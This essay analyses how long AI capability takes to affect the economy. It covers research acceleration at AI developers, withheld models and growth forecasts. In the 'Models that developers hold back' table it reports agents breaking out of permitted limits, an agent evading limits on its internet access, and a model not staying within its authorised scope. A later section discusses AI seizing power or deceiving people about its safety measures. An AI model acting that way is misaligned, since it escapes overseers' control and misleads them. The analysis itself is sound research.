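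Combining two kinds of evidence could tell these cases apart. Researchers could test models every few months on real claims from different insurers, include the cost of checking, and compare when AI first becomes worth using at each insurer with when that insurer starts using it. They could also check, as Demirer and colleagues did for programmers, whether the gains keep growing where the model stays the same. That comparison was possible for programmers because GitHub has public records, but insurers don't publish their claims records.

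## Inside the laboratories: early use, restricted release

AI developers use their own models and publish more about their use of AI than insurers do. If slow adoption causes most of the delay between AI ability and economic effect, the delay should be shortest in these companies. Their staff get a model before any customer does. They understand it better than most customers, do most of their work on computers, and need no regulator's approval to use it for research.

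Partly for these reasons, Tom Davidson expects AI to automate AI research before it automates the wider economy. He adds that a company with a strong model may gain more by using it to build a better one than by selling it. He therefore expects little delay between AI's gains in ability and its effect on AI research, even if other industries lag. He guesses that by the time AI can readily do a fifth of the economy's cognitive work, it will have automated 20 to 40% of the cognitive work in AI research and made that research 1.3 to 1.8 times as fast.

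### From writing code to leading research tasks

At Google, AI wrote 25% of new code in October 2024 and 75% in April 2026. At Anthropic, according to *When AI builds itself*, the share was more than 80% in May 2026, up from low single digits before the company introduced Claude Code in February 2025. Anthropic counts only lines that its engineers merged into production and that its records attribute to Claude. Its executives' estimate of 90% or more includes scripts and experimental code.

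Anthropic's engineers thus went from using little AI-written code to using it heavily in about fifteen months. They probably adopted it faster than that figure suggests, because the models improved throughout the period.

Anthropic has also tried to measure how much of its research AI does overall. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the scale Anthropic uses, which Epoch AI developed. It runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led under 1% of Anthropic's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26% in August. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or AL4, and none was at AL5.

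A modest improvement can produce a steep rise on such a scale. Suppose Claude could do 45% of a typical task from a general instruction in February and 55% in August. If "most" means more than half, this gain of ten percentage points would raise the share of tasks that Claude leads from zero to 100%. The ratings are also uncertain because Anthropic's own models made them, using Slack messages and other internal records.

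In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had an "automated research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, agents were running for 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labour in OpenAI's research organisation. Before June, they had run for less time than people worked. The median researcher used more than $600 worth of AI a day at the prices customers pay, and the researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000.

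These numbers measure use, so an agent that spends all night on a mistaken idea raises them as much as one that makes a discovery. OpenAI expects overall progress to grow more slowly than these measures. But some of the use clearly saves time. Several OpenAI teams have held office hours for researchers whose experiments had gone wrong. Attendance fell in 2026 as researchers took such problems to agents, and one team has stopped holding the sessions.

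### From no doubling to nearly double

Estimates of how much AI speeds up AI research rose quickly during 2026. In May, Benjamin Todd judged in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that researchers had become noticeably more productive, but probably not by enough to cause a large acceleration. In September, Anthropic still found no sustained doubling of its pace due to AI. Its documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, published that month, put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI).

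METR examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff from 12 August to 29 October. In a report published on 5 November, it concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though it thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives the main measurement behind this estimate. Scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

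The table compares this with other measures from Anthropic.

| Measure | Multiple | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Code merged per engineer per day, second quarter of 2026 | 8 | 2024 |
| Output of research staff, their own median estimate, March 2026 | 4 | Working without AI |
| Productivity with the newest internal model, staff polls, October 2026 | About 12 | Working without AI |
| Growth in test scores since October 2025 | 1.9 | Growth before October 2025 |

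METR treats the October polls as very weak evidence, because staff answered with little thought and individual gains differ from company-wide gains. The test scores are a much more direct measure of how fast the models improve, which is what matters here.

METR is confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause the acceleration. It attributes roughly 80% of the acceleration to AI, though it calls that number highly uncertain. On that estimate, AI alone made Anthropic about 1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.7 times as fast, which is consistent with Anthropic's September finding that AI had not doubled its pace. A 1.7-fold speedup is also near the top of the range that Davidson expected only once AI could readily do a fifth of the economy's cognitive work.

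The estimate may still be too high. METR points out that the index measures tasks that are easy to check, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Outsiders also can't examine much of the evidence, because Anthropic removed most of what METR considered most useful. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended this in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster.

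This is a general problem with evidence from inside the laboratories. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes this evidence as almost fully dependent on patchy, voluntary releases by companies. These companies gain from looking advanced, but Anthropic and OpenAI have also called for a slower pace, so it isn't obvious which way their interests would bias the figures.

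### Why heavy use adds so little speed

The earlier formula for software teams, in which one step in a chain gets faster, also applies here. Suppose half the time needed to improve a model goes to work that AI can speed up, such as writing code and analysing results, and the other half goes to waiting for experiments and deciding what to do next. If AI makes the first half four times as fast, overall progress becomes 1.6 times as fast. If AI makes it twelve times as fast, overall progress becomes 1.85 times as fast. Progress cannot more than double in speed unless the other half speeds up too. The equal split is only an assumption, but the example shows how staff could triple their estimate of AI's help while the company gained little.

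Experiments take up much of the other half. To find out whether a new training method works, researchers usually have to train a model with it, which can occupy many chips for weeks. In a talk at Anthropic in 2023, Davidson called this the strongest objection to a large acceleration. He did not think it decisive, because tireless AI researchers could catch bugs before an experiment starts, stop it as soon as the answer is clear, and learn more from the results. They could also focus on improvements that need little computing power, such as better instructions for an existing model or better software around it. Among OpenAI researchers who run experiments, the number of experiments per person reached a record in August 2026. But the company's supply of computing power had also grown, so agents may not be the only cause.

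People also have to check the work. Anthropic reports that human code review has become a bottleneck, and that its staff now produce far more new ideas and tools than the company can pursue. It has added an automatic reviewer, tested it on past changes, and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier failures of the company's chatbot website.

Choosing what to work on is harder to hand over to AI. In one Anthropic project, AI agents studied whether a weak AI model can supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers spent about a week on the problem and closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results. The agents closed 97% in 800 combined hours of work, using about $18,000 of computing. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells.

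Another of its tests compared Claude's choice of next step with the researcher's. Anthropic found 129 moments at which a researcher had made a poor choice, showed Claude the work up to that point and asked what to do next. A second copy of Claude, which knew how the session had ended, preferred the model's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64% of the time with Mythos Preview in April 2026, up from 51% with the best model of November 2025. At 127 other moments, where the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. Claude could therefore be useful as a second opinion for a researcher who is stuck, but letting it make every decision would also replace many good ones.

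### Fifteen minutes without help

The futurist Ramez Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, uses OpenAI's data to argue that its agents need more supervision than test results suggest. On research tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, the agents succeeded without human intervention 86% of the time. Naam estimates that the success rate falls to 80% for tasks of about 15 minutes, a length called the 80% time horizon. METR measured a horizon of about three hours for Claude Mythos Preview, mostly on software tasks. Naam converts GPT-5.6 Sol's score on Epoch's index into a horizon of about four hours, sixteen times as long as the one he finds inside OpenAI.

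Naam acknowledges that these are different kinds of tasks. Any human intervention also counts against the agent in the data, although some researchers may interrupt an agent that would have succeeded anyway. Researchers probably give agents harder problems as the models improve, too, which would hide some of the progress. Naam finds that the 80% horizon in July was about the same as the average for the first seven months of the year. But OpenAI reports that success rates generally rose over that period at several levels of difficulty. Both can be true if the improvement came mainly on longer tasks or on tasks that agents completed with some help. Over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours needed at least one intervention.

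These interventions are relevant to the dispute between Dwarkesh Patel and Dario Amodei over missing abilities. OpenAI's researchers have almost unlimited access to the models, know how to use them and want them to do more. If they still have to step in, the most likely reason is that the agents can't yet do the work reliably. Insurers have this problem too, along with slower approvals and older software, so faster approvals and newer software would not be enough to let AI work without human help.

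### Whether the loop can sustain itself

If AI speeds up the development of better AI, and that better AI speeds it up further, progress might accelerate without limit. In an example from Davidson's talk, one AI researcher writes three papers in three months, and the ideas in them double the efficiency of its own software. The same computers can now run two AI researchers. If the next doubling takes four papers, the two researchers finish them in two months, so progress speeds up even though the second doubling took more work. If it takes eight papers, they need four months and progress slows down.

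In general, if each doubling requires f times as much work as the one before, the time it takes changes by a factor of

f / 2.

Progress accelerates if f is less than 2. Epoch AI's early evidence on image-recognition software put f slightly below 2, according to Davidson, but the data were noisy and may not apply to other kinds of AI. The example assumes that AI does all the research and that nothing else limits it. As long as people and experiments still limit the work, doubling the number of AI researchers does not double the speed of research, so f must be further below 2 for progress to accelerate.

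Naam calculates that the loop would have to be roughly five to ten times as strong as it is now to sustain itself. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas are also sceptical. According to *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* on the economics blog Noahpinion, they found that each unit of AI progress has cost more than the last, and that new ideas in the field are probably getting harder to find.

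In September Naam could also argue that there was no sign of acceleration, but METR's later report weakens that argument, at least for Anthropic. METR also saw no evidence of limits in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop progress over the next twelve months, though it is not confident about this and changed its mind several times during the review. METR and Naam could both be right, because a loop that is too weak to sustain itself can still make progress much faster for a while. Even a temporary acceleration would bring customers better models sooner, provided the developers release them.

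### Models that developers hold back

During 2026 developers repeatedly kept strong models from customers, and sometimes from their own researchers.

| Date in 2026 | Restriction | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic gives Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations | Attackers could use its skill at finding software vulnerabilities |
| From 20 July | OpenAI shuts down and then restricts its training environment, and pauses reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks | Agents had broken out of their permitted limits |
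| 7 August | OpenAI allows GPT-6 Astra to run only in research environments with higher security | Early evidence that it might have critical cyber abilities |
| September | OpenAI sells Astra without its advanced cyber functions, which it reserves for a small group of testers | The company now rates those abilities as critical |
| Late September | OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models | An agent had evaded limits on its internet access |
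| Late September | OpenAI shelves the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | In internal tests it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope |

Reinforcement learning is training in which a model tries tasks and learns from the results. OpenAI itself described the July and August measures, while the Wall Street Journal reported the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra.

Slow customers caused none of these delays. Even a security company that had redesigned its whole business around Astra could not have bought the cyber functions in September. When GPT-6 Cyber followed nine weeks after Astra, it went only to vetted customers.

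Restricted models can still have large effects through the few organisations that get them. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities within weeks under Project Glasswing, its programme for securing important software. Even with so few users, deployment had a bottleneck, because the organisations responsible for that software could not fix the vulnerabilities as fast as the model found them.

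### Restricting a sale and pausing the training

In the earlier formula, a capability that appears at time t takes effect at t + L. A developer that withholds a finished model makes L longer, while one that pauses training makes t later for its next models. Both delay the effect on the economy, but withholding widens the gap between the best model in existence and the best on sale, and pausing narrows it.

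Suppose a developer's best internal model improves by 15 points a year on Epoch's scale, and the company normally sells each model two months after its staff get it. Customers are 2.5 points behind the staff. If the company holds each model back for another four months while development continues, they are 7.5 points behind. If its models are improving twice as fast, as Anthropic's recently were, the same six-month delay leaves customers 15 points behind. If the company instead stops development for four months but keeps releasing finished models on the usual schedule, customers catch up after two months, and every later model arrives four months later than it would have.

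METR's report shows a substantial gap between training a model and releasing it. Anthropic finished training three models between July and October that it had not released when the report came out on 5 November, so the oldest had gone unreleased for more than three months. Some of that time presumably went to further training and safety tests rather than deliberate withholding. The gap is large enough to affect estimates of progress. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model gave an acceleration in progress of about 1.7 times, and adding the unreleased models raised the figure to about 1.9.

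Whether a restriction also slows capability depends on who can still use the model. If staff can use a model that customers can't buy, it can still help build its successors, and may have more computing power available because it is not serving the public. OpenAI's rule of 7 August also limited the company's own work with Astra. In the following week, the computing power used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59%.

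But researchers moved most of that computing power to other models, whose share rose by 17%, offsetting about 85% of the fall. These figures imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the total, and that total computing use fell by only about 2%. The restriction slowed work on the most capable model far more than research as a whole, and some lessons from weaker models may later help improve stronger ones.

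The pauses were also short compared with the pace of release. If the two-week pause had stopped all progress at OpenAI, it would have set the company back a little over half a point on Epoch's scale, at the usual rate of progress. The September pause may have set OpenAI back more, since it covered training, tests and some other uses of the most capable models. OpenAI still released GPT-6.1 Sol at the end of that month and GPT-6.2 Astra by December. Customers therefore got a better Astra no more than about two months after the planned date of the release that OpenAI shelved.

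A pause at one company has even less effect on the best model available from any company, because rivals keep working. Anthropic argues that if a single laboratory stops, the main result is that another takes the lead. It would support a pause only if other leading developers also stopped and everyone could verify it. Amodei publicly called for a slower pace in September, but METR, whose review of Anthropic ran until the end of October, found that the company was still accelerating.

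Withheld models also make the deployment lag harder to measure. Suppose Anthropic's staff could use a model for insurance claims in July 2026, the company started selling it in January 2027, and most insurers used it by January 2030. Someone who knew only the public release date would count a lag of three years, but it was three and a half years from when the ability first existed. Insurers could not have shortened the first six months because the model was not yet on sale.

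## What a delay would mean for when AI transforms the economy

Even if forecasters agreed that every new AI system takes five years to go from the laboratory to wide use, they could still disagree about when AI will have a transformative impact, because their forecasts also depend on other assumptions. A transformative impact is an economic change on the scale of the industrial revolution, often expressed as a tenfold rise in the growth rate. Some forecasters expect this change to come late and gradually, and others expect it late and all at once. Some think the most important events could happen before growth changes at all. Others accept the delay for today's systems but expect very capable AI to remove it.

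### Late and gradual

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), which *Lab vs. Life* discusses in detail, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI's effects will be transformative but will take decades, as electricity's did. One of their premises is that people, organisations and laws adapt at their own speed, however good the technology is. They adapt especially slowly where errors are dangerous. For example, the hospital software company Epic made a tool for predicting sepsis that seemed accurate in the company's own tests. In hospitals, it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. After that, a hospital has good reason to insist on a long trial of the next tool.

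Their other premise is that AI can improve only as fast as people gain experience with it. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, became better at chess than any human after three hours of training against itself. Self-driving cars have taken more than two decades, because developers have to learn from trials on real roads. Narayanan and Kapoor think much valuable work is more like driving than chess. A lot of what firms know is secret or unwritten, and finding out how a drug or an economic policy works can require experiments on people, which societies limit for good reason.

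Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, explains why experience might be hard to replace. The internet contains the actual work of software developers, which is code, but only descriptions of most other jobs and advice about them. Training a model on these is like teaching it chess from commentary without any games. Reed thinks that AI researchers working in an isolated data centre could keep raising test scores without getting better at real jobs, because they would have no way to find out which results were useful. This fits METR's warning that its evidence of faster progress at Anthropic comes from tasks that are easy to check.

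But a need for experience doesn't by itself imply a delay of decades. If a good system for handling insurance claims requires five rounds of use and improvement, building it takes 15 years at three years per round, but two and a half years at six months per round. A few large insurers might also provide enough experience without the rest of the industry. Reed calls part of his argument a guess, and he doesn't expect the world to look normal in fifty years. He suggests AI companies may take over whole lines of business to get the data they need, which would shorten the delay.

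In *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow* (2025), the economist Tyler Cowen guesses that AI will add half a percentage point a year to economic growth. He is optimistic about the models themselves, but he expects slow adoption in government and other inefficient sectors, which make up a large part of the economy. Even if AI produces ten times as many good ideas for drugs, the number that reach patients still depends on how quickly regulators approve them. Humans will also soon be the weakest members of teams that include AI, so they will limit a team's output wherever it depends on the weakest member.

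Only some of these are reasons for a delay. A slow university may eventually catch up, but a person who can't make use of a cleverer colleague limits the gain for as long as they work together. Cowen's half a percentage point of extra growth a year is also far from transformative. If output would otherwise grow by 2% a year, it would be 16% larger after thirty years with the extra growth. Workers' reports of saved time, described earlier, already suggest a gain of 0.3 to 0.5 points a year. If those reports are right, his guess implies that better models will add little to that gain.

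### Late and sudden

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, draws a different conclusion in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He argues that intermediate systems are useful only after a lot of integration work, such as building special software and changing procedures. A later system could join a firm like a remote employee and need much less integration. He considers it plausible, though not certain, that such a system will arrive before firms finish integrating its predecessors, and that the economic value of AI will then jump because firms will go from using AI for a few tasks to handing it whole jobs.

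Tom Davidson makes a related argument in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*. He argues that because firms design jobs for people, giving a fifth of the tasks to a machine usually means restructuring the work, which typically takes decades. He expects AI to go from being able to do a fifth of cognitive tasks to all of them in about three years, which would be too short for this restructuring. He thinks partial automation would still come before full automation, but perhaps only slightly.

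Both arguments hold only if the lag shrinks fast enough for later systems to overtake earlier ones, and if an AI fits into a firm as easily as a person does. An insurer that hires an assessor knows what she may sign and who is liable for her mistakes. It would have to settle both questions for an AI, even one that did the work well.

A shortage of computing power could also spread the jump over several years. Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, cite an estimate that 60% of workers could work remotely at the height of the Covid-19 pandemic. With about 160 million workers in America, that is 96 million people. If an AI worked at human speed but around the clock, about 23 million copies could do all their work. A developer with enough chips to run one million copies could do about 4% of it, and the rest couldn't be done until more chips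 and power plants were built.

### Decisive events before growth changes

Daniel Kokotajlo, who now leads a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, argued in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020) that economic growth is a poor guide to what matters most about AI. He focused on the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. Progress in AI would cause both faster growth and a point of no return, but the two may require different AI abilities and may lag behind those abilities by different amounts of time. Anyone who expects both to happen at about the same time therefore has to show that the abilities are closely related and that the lags are similar.

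For example, AI that could greatly accelerate growth might appear in 2031 and take five years to deploy, while AI that could seize political power might appear in 2033 and take only one year. The seizure would then come in 2034, two years before growth accelerated, even though the AI capable of it appeared later.

Kokotajlo gives several reasons why the lags might differ in this way. Transforming the economy requires designing new products, building factories and competing with established firms, and the AI must be cheaper than the workers it replaces. A single system might be enough to control a political faction, even if it cost a million dollars a day to run. A dangerous AI might not need to take power openly if it could persuade the people in charge that its safety measures work, which many respected experts might already be telling them. Rival superpowers might also keep their best AI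 off the market, so that it changed the balance of power without raising economic output.

His historical example is the European conquest of much of the world. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies and dominated the oceans, but world output was still on roughly the same trend as in antiquity. The industrial revolution is usually dated from about 1760, and growth didn't pick up strongly until around 1850. Someone who followed only world output would have missed a shift of power that was already very hard to reverse.

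This shows that power can shift long before growth does, but it is weak evidence about how likely that is with AI. Kokotajlo himself warns against relying heavily on such analogies. The conquests also took about two centuries, so people had many other signs of what was happening.

Davidson gives about a 15% chance that AI becomes able to disempower humanity before it adds $3 trillion a year to the economy, though he calls this number especially uncertain. Adding $3 trillion requires automating only about 6% of cognitive tasks, and he expects AI to be able to do more than 60% of them before it could take over. Companies are also trying hard to make money from AI, and they have good reason to prevent a takeover. But $3 trillion is about 2.5% of world output. If AI added it over five years, annual growth would be half a percentage point higher, which is easy to miss. So even if Davidson is right,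 people watching growth figures might get little warning.

### AI that removes its own obstacles

Capable AI could help with more than its own installation. *Lab vs. Life* mentions that it might adapt itself to existing jobs, whereas firms had to restructure jobs around earlier technologies. If established firms hesitate, start-ups may take their customers, as Uber did despite taxi laws. Davidson thinks superhuman AI might even win over regulators honestly, for example by convincing them that it could cure diseases.

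He also describes how a long delay could end abruptly. If developers keep their best AI for research, they may not sell it widely until using it there no longer brings much progress. Customers would then receive several generations of improvement at once.

How much of the lag AI could remove depends on what causes it. Suppose an insurer needs five years to adopt AI: 30 months for technical work, training and redesign, 18 months for approvals, and 12 months for persuading managers. If AI makes the first part ten times as fast, the total falls from 60 months to 33. To get it below a year, AI would also have to change how regulators and managers decide. A record of few errors would help, but a regulator who wants to see a full year of results has to wait that long, however capable the system is.

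Davidson tentatively expects a substantial lag if AI remains under human control. He thinks it would take about ten years for AI use to rise from 20% of economic tasks to more than 95%. Workers and organisations that AI threatens to replace will try to block it, and people will be cautious about letting it make important decisions. If humans lose control of AI, he expects a much faster impact, as in Yudkowsky's scenario.

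### A delay or a ceiling

After a severe hailstorm, an AI might settle every insurance claim within a minute, but the number of roofers would still limit how many roofs get repaired that month. If insurers are slow to adopt the AI, homeowners face a delay that will eventually end. The shortage of roofers would limit repairs even after every insurer had adopted the AI, until somebody trained more roofers, built robots or invented roofs that need less repair.

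Davidson's growth model has such a ceiling. Unlimited cognitive work raises output only about fourfold if physical capital and technology stay the same. His *Takeoff speeds report* adds that going from 100 billion to a trillion AGIs might raise output by much less than a factor of two. If those numbers of AGIs correspond to 30 and 300 times today's cognitive work, the simplified formula used earlier gives a rise in output from 2.9 to 3.6 times its present level, an increase of 25%.

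Kording, who works on AI, and Marinescu, an economist, reach a similar result by dividing the economy into a physical sector and an intelligence sector. For example, a school needs teachers and classrooms as well as teaching materials. AI can improve the materials, but further improvements eventually make little difference if the teachers and classrooms stay the same. Kording and Marinescu call this intelligence saturation.

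It depends on the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how easily one input can replace another. If the two sectors have equal weight, the physical sector stays fixed and the elasticity σ is below 1, unlimited intelligence multiplies output by at most

2^(σ/(1 − σ)).

| Elasticity of substitution | Largest possible rise in output |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 0.67 | 4 times |
| 0.8 | 16 times |
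| 0.9 | 512 times |
| 1 or more | No limit |

The fourfold limit corresponds to an elasticity of two thirds. At 0.9, the limit is so high that it hardly matters, so a modest error in the elasticity could change the conclusion completely. Kording and Marinescu use the elasticity between labour and capital in manufacturing, which may be quite different from the elasticity between intelligence and physical work.

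They also cite evidence that returns to intelligence are already diminishing. Information technology added at most about one percentage point to annual growth at its height, and chatbots have so far saved workers little time. But slow deployment or the weakness of early models could also explain these small effects, so they don't show that a ceiling exists.

Tasks that AI can't do may limit output in the same way that scarce equipment does. The economists Jones and Tonetti calculated that if American businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950 but their machines had kept improving, productivity growth from 1950 to 2023 would have been 87% lower. Most of the growth came from automating more kinds of work, because the tasks left to people limited the gains from better machines. This suggests that AI will have a much larger economic effect by learning new tasks, such as inspecting a roof,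 than by improving at tasks it can already do, such as drafting letters.

However, output can keep growing without a ceiling even when people must still do an essential task. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) analyses an economy with an elasticity of 1, in which AI does all the cognitive work but people must still do some of the physical work. If physical work has a weight of 30%, people keep 30% of total income however much AI there is. A hundred times as much cognitive work multiplies output by 100^0.7, or about 25, and more would raise it further.

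### If AI can do nearly all the work

The fourfold limit holds only if physical capital stays fixed, but a richer economy can build more of it. In the simplified formula, with output and the capital stock K both set to 1 today, output is four times K once cognitive work is unlimited. Doubling the number of machines and buildings then doubles output, which pays for more of them.

Suppose the capital stock is worth three years of today's output, the world invests a quarter of its output, and 5% of capital wears out each year. At present, the stock grows by 0.25/3 − 0.05 = 3.3% a year. If the same capital produces four times as much, the stock grows by

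4 × 0.25/3 − 0.05 = 28%

a year, and output grows with it. A fourfold limit on the immediate gain is therefore compatible with an almost tenfold rise in the growth rate. The calculation assumes that nothing else runs short, including construction workers or robots to replace them.

Other models produce even faster growth. In Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh's *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), AI also automates research, so technology improves ever faster and output becomes infinite within a finite time. Trammell and Korinek point out in *Economic growth under transformative AI* that infinite output is physically impossible, and they treat such results as a description of how growth might behave until land, energy or another input runs short. Korinek and Suh also think that fixed inputs will probably slow growth eventually, but their model of automated research doesn't include those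 inputs.

According to *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023), from the American think tank FAI, these models depend on output rising exactly in proportion to capital. If it rises even slightly less, growth eventually slows, but that may take a long time. If output in the example rises with K^0.9 instead of K, it grows by about 25% a year at first, and still by 19% after the capital stock has grown tenfold.

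A more serious question is whether AI can replace nearly all labour. Understanding AI's *The case for—and against—rapid AI-driven growth* notes that Davidson's model of explosive growth requires robots that can do a wide range of physical work, such as fixing a leaking toilet. Experts on both sides broadly agreed that human-level AI would have a big economic impact, but they disagreed about how likely such AI is within a few decades.

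*The industrial explosion* suggests that AI could get around the shortage of robots, at least for a time, by directing human workers, which might raise physical output tenfold within a few years. That exceeds the fourfold limit, so it would require better production methods or more equipment. With robots, growth would depend on how quickly factories can build more factories. *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates the fastest possible rate from data on 398 American industries, including how much equipment each needs and how quickly it wears out. In a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, Davidson concluded that explosive growth by 2100 is "plausible but far from certain".

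### How to read a forecast

To predict when AI will transform the economy, we have to estimate when it will be capable enough and then add a lag. Many published forecasts give only the capability date. In January 2026 the AI Futures Project's model forecast fully automated AI coders by 2031, according to FAI's *Kurzweilomics Revisited* (2026). The project has since updated its forecasts. Even if the 2031 date is right, it covers only one kind of work, and we can't infer from it when insurers will use such systems or how much faster output will grow.

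The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives a median date of 2050 for AGI. Its definition is much more demanding, since AI must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The date also assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, to which the median expert gave a probability of 80%. Without that assumption, the probability of AGI by 2050 is roughly 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%, so the median would be later. Both dates concern AI's ability rather than economic growth, so the 19 years between 2031 and 2050 are not a deployment lag.

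We need assumptions to turn them into dates for wide use. If AI becomes capable of nearly all cognitive work three years after it can do all coding, it will reach that point in 2034. The table adds three possible lags to that date and to the institute's median.

| Ability arrives | Lag of 1 year | Lag of 10 years | Lag of 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2034 | 2035 | 2044 | 2064 |
| 2050 | 2051 | 2060 | 2080 |

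Someone who expects AGI in 2034 and a long lag may expect wide use later than someone who expects AGI in 2050 and a short lag. If AGI doesn't arrive until 2050, the lag after that could be short because firms will have had more time to reorganise around weaker systems. And if a ceiling limits output, even wide use may not transform the economy.

The lag is hard to calculate from surveys that ask for one date for AI ability and another for automation. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes a large survey of AI researchers with a median of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. It attributes part of the difference to deployment, which would suggest a lag of up to 69 years. But the survey asked when full automation would be feasible, not when firms would adopt it. The answers are also unstable,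 since a year earlier the dates were 2060 and 2164, a difference of 104 years. The expected lag is unlikely to have fallen by 35 years in one year, so differences in wording probably explain much of the gap between the dates.

### What growth statistics can warn of

Davidson suggests measuring the speed of AI's impact by the time it takes for annual economic growth to rise from 5% to 20%. He considers 5% growth, compared with about 3% today, a clear sign that something unusual is happening, and he expects people to struggle to keep up at 20%. How much warning these growth rates provide depends on which conclusion about the delay is right.

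| How the change comes | Growth figures beforehand | A better early sign |
|---|---|---|
| Late and gradually | A slow rise over many years | Higher productivity in the firms that reorganised first |
| Late and suddenly | Little change until shortly before | AI that can take over a whole job without changes to the firm |
| After decisive events | Possibly no change at all | Dangerous abilities, and who controls the best models |
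| With little lag | A rise soon after each gain in ability | A shorter time from release to wide use |

Growth statistics are most useful if change is gradual, but even then they can take decades to show it. If Cowen is right, AI adds half a percentage point a year to growth. Suppose growth varies around its trend by about 1.5 percentage points from year to year. The average over n years then has a standard error of 1.5/√n, so an extra half point takes 36 years to reach two standard errors, a common threshold for distinguishing a real change from chance. Data from individual firms could reveal the effect much sooner.

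If the change is sudden, we can infer little from ordinary growth about how close it is. Kokotajlo describes a scenario in which growth goes from 3% to 300% a year without stopping at 30%, because much more powerful AI arrives while firms are still installing the systems that could have produced 30%. He also says he has heard the argument that transformative AI must be more than five years away, since it would otherwise already be visible in the economy. That argument holds only if intermediate systems are widely used for years before transformative ones arrive.

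Growth can also be a misleading measure of AI's impact after powerful AI exists. If equipment is scarce, adding hundreds of billions of AGIs might raise output only slightly while greatly changing military power or the speed of research. Davidson therefore tracks AI's abilities separately from its effect on output. A large acceleration in growth would be easier to interpret, because he sees few other developments that could cause one. He would attribute most of it to AI unless there were another clear cause, such as recovery from a war or disaster.
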